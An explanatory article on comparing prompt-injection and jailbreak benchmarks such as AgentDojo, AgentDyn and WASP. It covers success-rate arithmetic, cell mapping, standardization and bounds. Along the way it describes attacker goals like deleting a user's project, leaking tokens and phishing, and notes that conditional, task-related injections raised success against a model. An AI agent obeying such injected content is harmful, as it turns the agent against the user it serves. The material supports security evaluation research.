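# Comparing attack benchmarks that share only some applications and attacker goals

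## What an attack benchmark measures and how two benchmarks can overlap

An attack benchmark is a set of test cases that measures how often attacks on an AI system succeed. Some benchmarks test chatbots, where the usual attack is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Others test agents, which are language models that read web pages, send email or edit files on a user's behalf. The typical attack on an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a user's task. The main result of both kinds of benchmark is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieved the attacker's goal.

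If one paper reports an ASR of 20% for its attack and another reports 87%, the second attack is not necessarily stronger. The second team may have chosen a weaker model, easier goals, more tries per case or a looser definition of success, and any of these could produce the gap by itself. If the two teams covered some of the same software and attacker goals, a narrower comparison may still be possible, and how narrow it is depends on what each benchmark contains.

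### The parts of a benchmark

WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, has the usual parts of an attack benchmark. The target is the system under attack, which consists of a model, its settings and its scaffold (the software that lets the model act as an agent). In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested five models in three scaffolds. One scaffold gives the model screenshots, and the other two mainly give it a text outline of each page. The application is the software in which a test case takes place. WASP has two applications: a self-hosted copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and a forum that stands in for Reddit.

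Each case pairs a user task with an intent. The user task is the harmless job the user gives the agent, such as adding a thumbs-up to a GitLab issue (a bug report or request posted on a project's page). The intent is what the attacker wants to happen, such as the agent deleting the user's project. Papers also call it an adversarial objective, an injection task or a goal. The injection point is where the attacker can write. In WASP, the attacker can open issues and write posts and comments, as any registered user could, but cannot change the page layout or edit other people's text. The attack is the text placed at the injection point, or the procedure that generates that text.

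A person, a program or another model then judges whether the attack worked. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, a program inspects the simulated world after the run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether an email was sent or money moved. WASP uses two judges. In the same 84 runs with OpenAI's o1 model, GPT-4o classified the attack as having diverted the agent from its user's task in 85.7% of cases, while a rule-based check of the final state showed that the attacker's goal was accomplished in 16.7%. One experiment with one set of attacks can therefore produce a pair of numbers much like 87 and 20.

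The attempt budget is how many tries an attack gets before a case counts as a failure. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sometimes runs a collection of attacks on each case and counts a success if any of them works, which models an attacker who always picks the best attack for each case.

With these parts in place the arithmetic is simple. Let y be 1 for a case if the judge accepts at least one of the permitted tries, and 0 otherwise. For n cases,

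ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

The formula for attack success rate (ASR) doesn't account for applications or intents, so the rate depends on the mix of cases the benchmark's builders wrote. It also depends on the attack used. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of single-step tool use, against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The benchmark's stock attack never succeeded, while the best of several attacks they trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 97% of cases. Reports of ASR on InjecAgent therefore need to name the attack.

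### Cells, and four kinds of overlap

The useful unit for comparing two benchmarks is the cell, which pairs one application with one intent. The table below shows the cells of two invented benchmarks, A and B.

| Application | Delete data | Gain access to the account | Leak private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | A, B | A, B | A |
| Forum | A | A | B |
| Email | – | B | B |

Each benchmark has five cells, and their overlap is the two cells that both cover. The benchmarks share two applications and all three intents, but neither of those counts measures how many like-for-like comparisons are available.

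In the forum row, A and B share an application but no intent. This overlap is weaker than it looks, because goals within one application differ a good deal in difficulty. On WASP's forum, one attacker goal is to have the agent downvote a post, while another requires it to find the user's list of blocked accounts and send it to a web address the attacker controls. AgentDojo's goals take from one to twenty steps. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code.

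The column for leaking private data has the opposite pattern, one intent in different applications. Real benchmarks have similar overlaps. AgentDojo includes a goal of sending a colleague a phishing link on the messaging service Slack, and WASP includes one of sending a phishing message to the author of a forum post. A rate for phishing on one benchmark may not carry over to the other, because results can vary with the environment even when the attack stays the same. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks and the same attack in three environments for proactive assistants, agents that make suggestions without a request for each one. The attacker wanted the user, played by another model, to accept a particular product or option. The attack raised acceptance by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the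 last. The environments differ in how an assistant retrieves information about its user and when it makes suggestions, and benchmarks that share an intent can still differ in these ways.

A shared cell is better evidence, though two cases in the same cell can still differ in user task, injection point and attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) keeps all 12 of WASP's GitLab goals but changes the user's request, the issue titles and the format of the injections. In the original WASP, the agent can post its comment without reading the issue description that holds the injection. In the new version, it has to read the description to choose between two comments. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, uses the same 12 goals with no injected text. Scripts carry out the attacker's actions directly, imitating an agent that the attacker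 already controls. These scripted attacks test only whether the sandbox stops the action, whereas a success rate from the original WASP mostly reflects whether an agent follows an injection and can complete the attacker's task.

The most misleading kind of overlap is a shared label that covers different things. A table might put GitLab and Gitea in one row because both are code-hosting software, but they are separate programs with different pages and menus for an agent to navigate. Labels for attacker intents have the same problem. In WASP, "gaining access" covers six GitLab goals, including adding the attacker to a project as an owner, while on the forum it means changing the email address on the user's account. Calling both "account compromise" would merge two quite different actions. Labels can also separate actions that belong together. WASP classifies creating a deploy token and sending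 it to the attacker as "exfiltration", but creating an access token and sending it as "gaining access".

### Mapping one benchmark's intents onto another's

Since labels mislead in both directions, a mapping should start from what the judge checks. For each goal, the person doing the mapping (the coder) writes down the action, the thing acted on, and the end state that counts as success. For "Add my coworker to the project as an Owner", the action is changing a project's membership, the thing acted on is the user's project, and the end state is that the attacker's account appears with owner rights. Two goals match if both judges would count the same end state as success. Looser matches, where two goals do the same kind of harm by different steps, are worth recording separately. WASP's goal of adding the attacker as a maintainer and then exporting the project would be only a looser match for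 an "add a collaborator" goal, because it also requires the export.

The coder also needs a rule for cases that involve several applications. For example, an injected email may tell an agent to make a bank transfer, and *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated system for finding attacks on web agents, looks specifically for attack paths that cross applications. One workable rule is to assign the cell by the application where the attacker's action takes place and record the injection point in a separate column. Other rules would also work, as long as the coder applies the same one to both benchmarks and commits to it before anyone looks at the success rates. A coder who knows the rates can draw the cell boundaries to make the comparison flattering.

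Two people should do this independently, because the judgments are harder than they look. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from language models with human reference labels under written rules. In one of the disagreements it prints, an AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection asks for a transfer that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. The model labelled the injection as related to the user's task because it altered a payment. The human label was "unrelated" because paying a bill and leaking a subscription are different aims. Both readings are reasonable, and a lone coder would have chosen one without anyone learning that the other was possible.

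The two coders should report more than the percentage of decisions on which they agree. Most pairs of goals from two benchmarks obviously do not match, so agreement will be high whatever happens in the doubtful cases. Suppose the coders examine 40 pairs, each declares 4 matches, and only 2 of the matches coincide. They agree on 36 of 40 decisions, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

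κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is mediocre. The raw counts show the disagreement more plainly, since both coders accepted only 2 of the 6 pairs that either called a match. Some disputes will remain after discussion, and the honest way to handle them is to compute the overlap both with and without the disputed pairs.

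### What AgentDojo, AgentDyn and WASP cover

AgentDojo groups its cases into four suites: Workspace (email, a calendar and a cloud drive), Slack (messages, web pages and files), Travel (hotels, restaurants, flights and car rentals) and Banking (transfers and statements). Within each suite, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces three more suites that follow the same pattern: Shopping, GitHub and Daily Life. Each has 20 user tasks, and they have 9, 9 and 10 attacker goals respectively. Pairing each task with each goal in its suite gives 180 + 180 + 200 = 560 cases. The three suites use seven applications in total. AgentDyn and AgentDojo have no suites in common, but they share several kinds of software.

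WASP is smaller, with 84 cases, 48 of them in GitLab. It combines 12 GitLab goals and 9 forum goals with two user tasks per site and two templates for phrasing the injection. Its "Reddit" runs on an open-source forum program called Postmill, so a benchmark that listed Postmill among its applications would overlap with WASP even though the names differ.

| Application | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
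|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar, files | yes | yes | – |
| Banking | yes | yes | – |
| Web pages read through a tool | yes | yes | – |
| Team messaging | Slack | – | – |
| Travel booking | yes | – | – |
| Shopping | – | yes | – |
| Code hosting | – | GitHub, simulated | GitLab, live copy |
| Forum | – | – | Postmill, as "Reddit" |

AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover similar applications, but their cases differ more than the table suggests. An AgentDyn user task takes 7.1 steps and involves 3.17 applications on average, compared with 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications in AgentDojo. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way, while all of AgentDyn's do. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions in the content the agent reads, such as a request to enter a one-time password, so an agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds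 there.

Even within the row for web pages, the two benchmarks place the injected instruction differently. AgentDojo puts it in the main text of a user's personal website, while in AgentDyn it can only appear in an advertising banner. Li and colleagues object to AgentDojo's placement because the website's owner, who is harmless, would never have written the instruction there. They report that Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, and they take this as a sign that AgentDyn's attack designs are more demanding. They may be right, but the user tasks, the goals, the injection points and some of the applications all differ between the benchmarks, so the two totals are not enough to tell which difference mattered.

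Classifying the user tasks can show such differences. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's tasks by how much they leave open. A request to change a password to a given word is fully specified. A request to buy a smart watch leaves a parameter open: which watch to buy. A request to check an urgent email from Alice and do what it asks leaves the action itself open, so the agent has a legitimate reason to take instructions from an email. Two cases with the same application and intent pose different problems for a defence if their user tasks differ in how much they leave open.

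AgentDyn and WASP share only the code-hosting row, where AgentDyn's agent calls named GitHub functions and WASP's agent clicks through GitLab's pages. AgentDojo and WASP share no rows. Shilov and colleagues report results on all three benchmarks for the same models, which helps in judging a defence broadly, but the three rates are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

### One name, more than one test set

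Two papers that name the same benchmark may have used different cases, so it helps to check this before comparing two benchmarks. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentDojo as having 629 attack cases, while *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives 949. Both totals are right. The first follows from the task counts in Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), and the second from the counts by suite in Chang and colleagues.

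| Suite | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases in the set of 629 | Cases in the set of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All of the growth is in Workspace, where 40 user tasks are now each paired with 14 attacker goals instead of 6. This raises Workspace's share of the benchmark from 38% to 59%. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of Workspace cases and 50% of all others, and the new goals are as hard as the old ones. Its ASR falls from 34.7% on the smaller set to 26.4% on the larger, though neither the attack nor the target has changed. If the four suites are weighted equally, as AgentDyn does with its three, the ASR is 40% on both sets. The averaging method hardly matters in AgentDyn because its suites are nearly equal in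 size.

The new goals probably come from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark listed by NIST, the US standards institute, which added Workspace goals about stealing data in bulk. AgentDojo's maintainers later adopted these goals, which fits the jump from 6 to 14. The modified copy also fixes bugs, leaves out some tasks that its makers thought poor, and adds an environment for attacks that try to run code in a terminal. Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations hosted by the UK government, has its own version of *AgentDojo* that by default replaces Workspace with an enlarged suite called workspace_plus, so the name "AgentDojo" now refers to several related test sets.

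It can similarly be unclear which cases a paper means by AgentDyn. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes AgentDyn as supporting AgentDojo's four original domains and adding three, but Li and colleagues' 560 cases are all in the three new suites. AgentDojo's enlarged Workspace suite happens to have 560 cases too, so even a correct case count may not identify the set. Readers can identify it if the paper gives the software version and the number of cases per suite.

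### Differences that cells do not record

How hard an injection is to resist depends on much more than its application and intent. Chang and colleagues proposed nine further dimensions, each with two categories. They classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system, because the same sentence can be an attack in one context and a legitimate request in another.

| Dimension | One category | The other category |
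|---|---|---|
| Source label | source the system does not trust | source the system trusts |
| Fragmentation | one piece of injected content | several pieces that work together |
| Visibility | visible to the user | hidden from the user |
| Interpretability | readable as it stands | needs decoding or translation |
| Conditionality | applies at once | applies only if a condition holds |
| Agent state | no lasting change to the agent | lasting change, for example to its memory |
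| Topic | unrelated to the user's task | related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | changes which actions the agent takes | changes only the content of its actions or answers |
| Original task | disrupts the user's task | leaves the user's task intact |

They then annotated nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP, at the finest level each one's materials allowed. For AgentDojo, they annotated every pairing of a user task with an attacker goal. For LLMail-Inject, which holds 208,095 attacks from a public competition, they annotated four scenarios, since the scenarios fix the attacker's goal and the intended effect. They had to leave some labels blank. AgentDojo does not specify whether the system trusts the content that carries an injection, and the agent in WASP works through generic clicks and keystrokes, so it has no named actions to use in labeling the intended effect.

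Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks that use a single visible piece of plainly readable text, apply immediately and leave no lasting trace in the agent. Hidden, conditional and memory-altering attacks appear mainly in benchmarks that researchers built specifically to study them. Chang and colleagues paired each of the nine dimensions with every other, which gives 36 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Nineteen of these combinations (13%) occur in none of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that join two of the less common categories, 15 (42%) are missing.

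These figures depend on which nine benchmarks were included, and AgentDyn was not one of them. A combination also counts as covered if even one benchmark contains it, so 87% is a generous figure. The gaps can matter in practice. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's Workspace suite on which GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attack, and had another model rewrite them so that the injection was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 17.5% (7 of 40 cases).

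None of the nine dimensions records the application or the particular harm the attacker intends. Two benchmarks could therefore have identical profiles on all nine without sharing a cell, or share a cell and have opposite profiles within it. The labels are best kept as extra columns beside the map of cells. The cheapest model that Chang and colleagues tried labelled 1,049 cases for 91 cents, so labelling every case is affordable, though a person still needs to review disputed labels, like the one on the bill payment.

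## Theory: when two success rates can be compared, and what reweighting and bounds add

Two benchmarks can share cells and still report success rates that measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, using chatbot jailbreaks as their main example. They conclude that many published comparisons do not support the claims researchers base on them. Their framework addresses what a success rate means, while older methods from demography, economics and medicine provide ways to calculate comparisons when benchmarks only partly overlap.

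### What a success rate estimates

The argument begins with a clinical trial in which doctors randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. That difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better requires generalizing to other patients and accepting three-year survival as the measure of "better", when side effects or cost may matter too. The same reasoning applies if a new jailbreak succeeds in 65% of test cases and an older one in 40%. The gap is a fact about those runs, but calling the new jailbreak superior requires generalizing beyond them and accepting success rate as the measure of "better".

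What the doctors want to know is the survival rate among everyone who might receive the treatment. Statisticians call this underlying quantity the estimand, and the 65% from the trial is an estimate of it. An ASR is an estimate too. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, its estimand is

α = the probability of success under criteria s, for a goal drawn at random from a distribution D, under conditions C.

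The criteria s define success as judged by an ideal adjudicator, whom the benchmark's judge only approximates. The distribution D specifies which goals an attacker might have and how common each is. The conditions C cover the attacker's knowledge and resources, and whether they may tune the attack on the target itself. The estimand also depends on how the experimenter combines several tries into one result. A goal is a harmful request for a chatbot, but the closest equivalent for an agent is a whole test case, so a benchmark's mix of cells helps define the quantity its ASR estimates.

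A comparison then has to meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. If the doctors compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, adding more patients would not make the comparison meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues found an equivalent problem in a published jailbreak study, where one method got a single response per request and its rival counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful.

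Differences in the goal distribution can also break coherence, and this is the main danger when two benchmarks overlap only in part. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss this problem in studies that compare a model's ASR across types of harm. These studies don't calibrate the difficulty of the requests, so the adult-content requests may be a much easier test than the hate-speech ones. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the comparison if each distribution describes something real, such as the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system. The difference then shows which harm is more frequent in use, but not which one the model is inherently more prone to.

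The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. For example, a study of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something rather than asking it to do it. A judge can also produce a gap in ASR between two equally safe systems if it makes more mistakes on one system's output than on the other's.

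Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's cases, the benchmark no longer measures what it did before. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, researchers need one definition of toxicity but different test material. Likewise, two agent benchmarks with different user tasks might estimate the same quantity if both sets of tasks fairly represent the same kind of use. Researchers would have to argue that they do, and it is not enough that both benchmarks run on GitLab.

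Much red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) looks only for examples of successful attacks, and the argument doesn't apply to it. A single run in which an injected comment leads an agent to delete a user's project proves that the attack can work, regardless of which other cases were tested. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use. Their conditions apply once someone turns the examples into a rate and compares it with another.

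Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism but rejects the inference that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur instead proposes stating two hypotheses and computing how far a result should shift the odds between them. Suppose a model produces harmful output in either 1% or 0.5% of cases. If 138 independent cases produce no harmful output, the odds shift by a factor of two toward the lower rate. By the same reasoning, a high ASR may reveal little about a target. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its success rate doesn't help distinguish them. It may still be an excellent attack, so a paper needs to state whether it is ranking attacks or targets.

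### The overall rate as a weighted sum

An overall ASR is an average over cases, and grouping the cases by cell gives

ASR = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where r is the success rate within a cell and w is that cell's share of the benchmark's cases. The attack and the target determine the rates. The weights come from whoever built the benchmark.

Two hypothetical papers, A and B, test the same target on the same two attacker goals in one application, with the same judge and attempt budget. The attacker's goal is to make the agent post a link in most of paper A's cases and delete an account in most of paper B's.

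| | Success at posting a link | Success at deleting an account | Share of cases (link / deletion) | Reported ASR | ASR with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 20% | 80 / 20 | 68% | 50% |
| Attack B | 90% | 30% | 20 / 80 | 42% | 60% |

Attack B is better in both cells, yet paper A reports the higher overall success rate, by 26 percentage points. When the two cells are weighted equally for both attacks, B is ahead by 10 points.

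Demographers faced this problem in the 1840s, as Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, recount. Edwin Chadwick had compared the health of English districts by the average age at which people died. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and asked what each district's figure would have been with the age mix of London. This is direct standardization. It keeps each population's own rates and applies one common set of weights, s, to all of them:

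standardized ASR = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to split a gap between two crude rates into a part from the rates and a part from the mix. For two attacks, with rates a and b and weights u and v in each cell,

gap = Σ (a − b)(u + v)/2 + Σ (u − v)(a + b)/2.

The first sum compares the attacks at the average of the two mixes, which gives (−10 × 0.5) + (−10 × 0.5) = −10 points. The second compares the mixes at the average of the two attacks' success rates, 85% for links and 25% for deletions, which gives (0.6 × 85) − (0.6 × 25) = +36 points. The two sums add up to the reported gap of +26 points. Attack A appears to lead only because its easier cases outweigh a real deficit of 10 points.

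Reversals like this are usually called Simpson's paradox. Keiding and Clayton point out that Edward Simpson's own lesson in 1951 was subtler. He showed that, for the same table of numbers, the grouped comparison can be right in one setting and the overall comparison in another, depending on what causes what. It makes sense to group cases by application and intent because the benchmark sets both before the attack begins, but grouping by something the attack influences can mislead. For example, if one attack is good at luring the agent to the page that holds the injection, comparing only runs in which the agent opened that page would ignore part of what makes the attack strong.

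### What standardization needs

Standardization needs a success rate for each cell, but many papers publish only totals. A total and the number of cases in each cell still loosely limit what the cell rates can be. If paper A reports only an 80/20 mix and an ASR of 68%, the rate for posting links must lie between 60% and 85%, but the rate for deletions could be anything from 0% to 100%. With equal weights, A's standardized ASR could be anywhere from 42.5% to 80%, and B's, by the same reasoning, from about 26% to 64%. These ranges overlap too much to rank the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems of coherence and validity are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs, so they ran new experiments.

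Every cell with a nonzero weight also needs cases from both papers. Reweighting can make a small cell count for more, but it cannot supply a rate for an empty one. Small cells are also a problem, because a handful of runs may decide the result. *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2017) describes a check for this called the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the case weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose paper A has 100 cases and a reader reweights them to paper B's mix, so that each of the 80 link cases counts as a quarter of a case and each of the 20 deletion cases counts as four. The effective sample size is 100² / 325, or about 31. The figure is approximate, but a large drop is a warning that the two benchmarks have little in common.

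Even with equal weights, the comparison is noisy. If both papers ran 100 independent cases, the standard error of B's 10-point lead is about 6.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +23 points, so the data do not rule out a small advantage for A.

The weights need a justification because they can determine which attack leads. In the example, B leads by 10 points in both cells, so any weights give it the same 10-point lead. Real gaps are rarely equal across cells. If B's success rate at deletions were 10% instead of 30%, each attack would win one cell by 10 points. B would then lead by 74% to 68% with paper A's mix, and A would lead by 32% to 26% with paper B's mix. Each team could report that its own attack had won by adopting the other's mix, a choice that would look generous.

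In a similar case in medicine, two manufacturers of drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis, each had patient-level data from their own trial but only a published summary of their competitor's. Each reweighted its own patients to resemble the competitor's and found its own drug superior. Phillippo and colleagues note that the two results need not conflict, since they apply to different populations. They recommend that every such analysis state its target population, because it was still unclear which trial better resembled the patients for whom a health service was choosing.

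For attack benchmarks, the most defensible weights are those that suit the decision being made. A company that wants to know how often real attacks on its email agent would succeed should weight the cells by how often it expects attackers to try each goal in each application. Those frequencies are usually unknown, and attackers who can choose freely will concentrate on the goals that work, so an average may understate the danger. Equal weights, which the statistician Udny Yule discussed for death rates in 1934, are a common fallback and don't favour either paper's mix. However, they depend on how finely the coder divides the cells, since splitting one intent into three triples its weight relative to the others.

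Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher saw in 1915 that different standard populations lead to different answers, and that people would usually object to any one of them. They tried using the data to find the weights that made the difference between two populations largest, but some of those weights could be negative. A more transparent approach is to fix one set of weights in advance and also report how much the answer changes under others. In the modified example, A's lead ranges from −10 to +10 points as the weight shifts from links to deletions. Any summary should also be accompanied by the cell rates. Kitagawa warned, in a passage that Keiding and Clayton quote, that one overall figure cannot replace comparing the separate rates.

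### When a cell's rate carries over

Reweighting also assumes that a cell's rate would stay the same if the attack moved to the other benchmark. This assumption can fail, as deaths among Danish doctors show. In one set of records, 341 doctors died between 1815 and 1870. The statistician Harald Westergaard calculated how many deaths to expect if doctors had died at the same rate as other men of their age. National death rates gave 301, which suggested that medicine was an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside gave 392, which suggested the opposite. Doctors were concentrated in the towns, where people generally died younger, which grouping by age alone had concealed. Westergaard advised subdividing until further subdivision no longer changed the result.

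Cells can be too coarse in the same way. Suppose an attack on a code-hosting site succeeds in 70% of cases where the user's request leaves the agent's action open, and in 10% of cases where the request is fully specified. If 90% of paper A's user tasks are open and 10% of paper B's are, the same attack on the same target has an ASR of 64% in A's version of the cell and 16% in B's. Standardizing over applications and intents would not remove this difference. Dividing the cells further by how open the request is would remove it, but would leave fewer cases in each cell and fewer cells that both papers cover.

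Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of when a result carries over from one setting to another, which they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know a treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z).

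This is direct standardization again, with its main assumption stated explicitly. The formula can fail if the researchers recorded only language skill, which in this example is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment's effect. Suppose New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn the language younger. The average effect is then the same in both cities, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the ages do differ, the researchers need an adjustment. Both situations can produce identical data on skill. No statistical test on those data can distinguish them, so the researchers have to know why skill differs between the cities.

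An intent label is often a stand-in of this kind. Account deletion may be hard because models classify it as harmful, or because it takes eight clicks in one program. If the clicks are the obstacle, the success rate may be very different on a site where deletion takes one click, and reweighting by intent would not correct for that difference.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes in each setting and mark every place where the two settings might differ. Leaving a place unmarked means assuming that the settings are the same there. They note that researchers would rather list threats to generalization than state assumptions, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". A comparison of two attack benchmarks could use a list instead of a diagram, covering the model version, scaffold, user tasks, injection points, judge and attempt budget, with a reason for treating each one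 as equal.

### Bounds for cells that nobody tested

Where one attack has no results, a reader can still calculate how much the missing results could matter. Let w be the weight of the overlap in the chosen mix, r the attack's success rate there, and x its unknown rate in the remaining cells. Then

overall ASR = wr + (1 − w)x.

Since x is a rate, it lies between 0 and 1, so the overall ASR lies between wr and wr + (1 − w). If the overlap has 30% of the weight and the attack succeeds in 60% of the cases there, the lower end is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% and the upper end is 18% + 70% = 88%.

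Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range without determining its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical error, which shrinks as a sample grows. With 40 shared cases, the 60% in the example has a margin of error of about ±15 points, which moves each end of the range by less than 5 points. Running thousands more cases on the overlap would remove nearly all of that error, but the range would still be 70 points wide because the untested cells carry 70% of the weight.

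The width of such a range accurately measures what the data leave open, even if the range seems too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran tried bounds of this sort in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up as too conservative. It adds that bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero. Quoting 60% as the attack's overall ASR, however, would mean assuming that the attack does equally well in cells where nobody has tried it. When such assumptions are untenable, Manski calls the conclusions that rest on them "wishful extrapolation".

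The same calculation works for a difference between two attacks. If attack A leads by d on the overlap, its overall lead is wd plus (1 − w) times its unknown lead elsewhere, which could be anything from −100 to +100 points. A is certain to lead overall only if wd > 1 − w, or

w > 1 / (1 + d).

With a lead of 85 points on the overlap, w must exceed 1 / 1.85, or about 54%. With a lead of 10 points, it must exceed about 91%. Even if one attack always succeeds on the overlap and the other never does, the overlap must carry more than half the weight for its results alone to settle which attack is better over the full set of cells.

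Each paper's results on its own cells also help a good deal. In the cells that only paper A covers, attack A's rate is known and only B's is missing. The next example keeps the 30% overlap and splits the remaining weight equally between the two papers' own cells.

| Cells | Weight | Attack A | Attack B | A's lead in these cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by both | 30% | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| Covered only by paper A | 35% | 80% | unknown | between −20 and +80 |
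| Covered only by paper B | 35% | unknown | 10% | between −10 and +90 |

From the overlap alone, A's overall lead could be anywhere from −58 to +82 points. Adding each paper's results on its own cells narrows that range to +1.5 to +71.5 points. The lower end is (0.3 × 40) − (0.35 × 20) − (0.35 × 10) = +1.5, so attack A is ahead overall even if every missing result goes against it. A did well on its own cells and B did badly on its own, which limits how far the missing results could favour B. A's overall rate must lie between 46% and 81%, and B's between 9.5% and 44.5%.

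This conclusion is fragile. Cells that neither paper covers would widen the range again, and if they carried a tenth of the weight, the sign would no longer be certain. The calculation also takes each paper's results at face value. If paper A had a weaker target or a more lenient judge, its 80% is the wrong rate to use in the table, and the bounds are wrong too.

Assumptions can narrow a range further. If there is good reason to think the attack in the first example would succeed in 20% to 80% of the untested cases, its overall ASR lies between 32% and 74%, rather than between 18% and 88%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends treating identification as a matter of degree, which suits this problem. An analyst can start from the widest range, add one assumption at a time and show how much each one narrows the range. A reader who rejects the last assumption can then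 use the range before it.

### Comparing attacks through a shared baseline

Medicine has a further method for treatments that no trial has compared directly. Suppose one trial tests drug B against a placebo and another tests drug C against a placebo. Comparing the two drugs' recovery rates would be a mistake, as *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains, because part of each rate is a placebo effect and the patients in one trial may have been healthier to begin with. The better approach is to compare each drug's advantage over its own placebo group:

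C's lead over B = (C − placebo, in C's trial) − (B − placebo, in B's trial).

Phillippo and colleagues call a comparison of this kind anchored and a direct comparison of the two drugs' results unanchored. In attack research, the natural anchor is an older attack that both papers ran as a baseline. Suppose the first paper reports 60% for its new attack and 40% for the baseline, and the second reports 70% for its new attack and 60% for the same baseline. The second attack leads by 10 points in an unanchored comparison, but the first leads by 10 in an anchored one, because it beat the baseline by 20 points and the second beat it by only 10. The baseline's higher success rate in the second paper suggests that the paper's target was weaker or its cases easier.

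The two approaches differ in what has to stay the same from one paper to the other.

| Comparison | What must be the same in both papers |
|---|---|
| Anchored, without reweighting | the attack's average advantage over the baseline |
| Anchored, with reweighting | the attack's advantage over the baseline within each kind of case |
| Unanchored, with reweighting | the attack's own success rate within each kind of case |

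The unanchored assumption is much stronger. Phillippo and colleagues distinguish prognostic variables, which affect the outcome, from effect modifiers, which change how much difference the treatment makes. A model that follows injected instructions more readily may raise the success of every attack by a similar amount. This difference is prognostic, so subtracting the baseline removes it. Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a filter that blocks the new attack but not the baseline, because the filter is an effect modifier. An anchored comparison therefore has to account only for the effect modifiers that differ between the papers, while an unanchored one also has to account for every prognostic variable. Phillippo and colleagues say this is widely accepted to be very hard. They would allow an unanchored comparison only where no common comparator exists, and only with an estimate of the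 remaining error.

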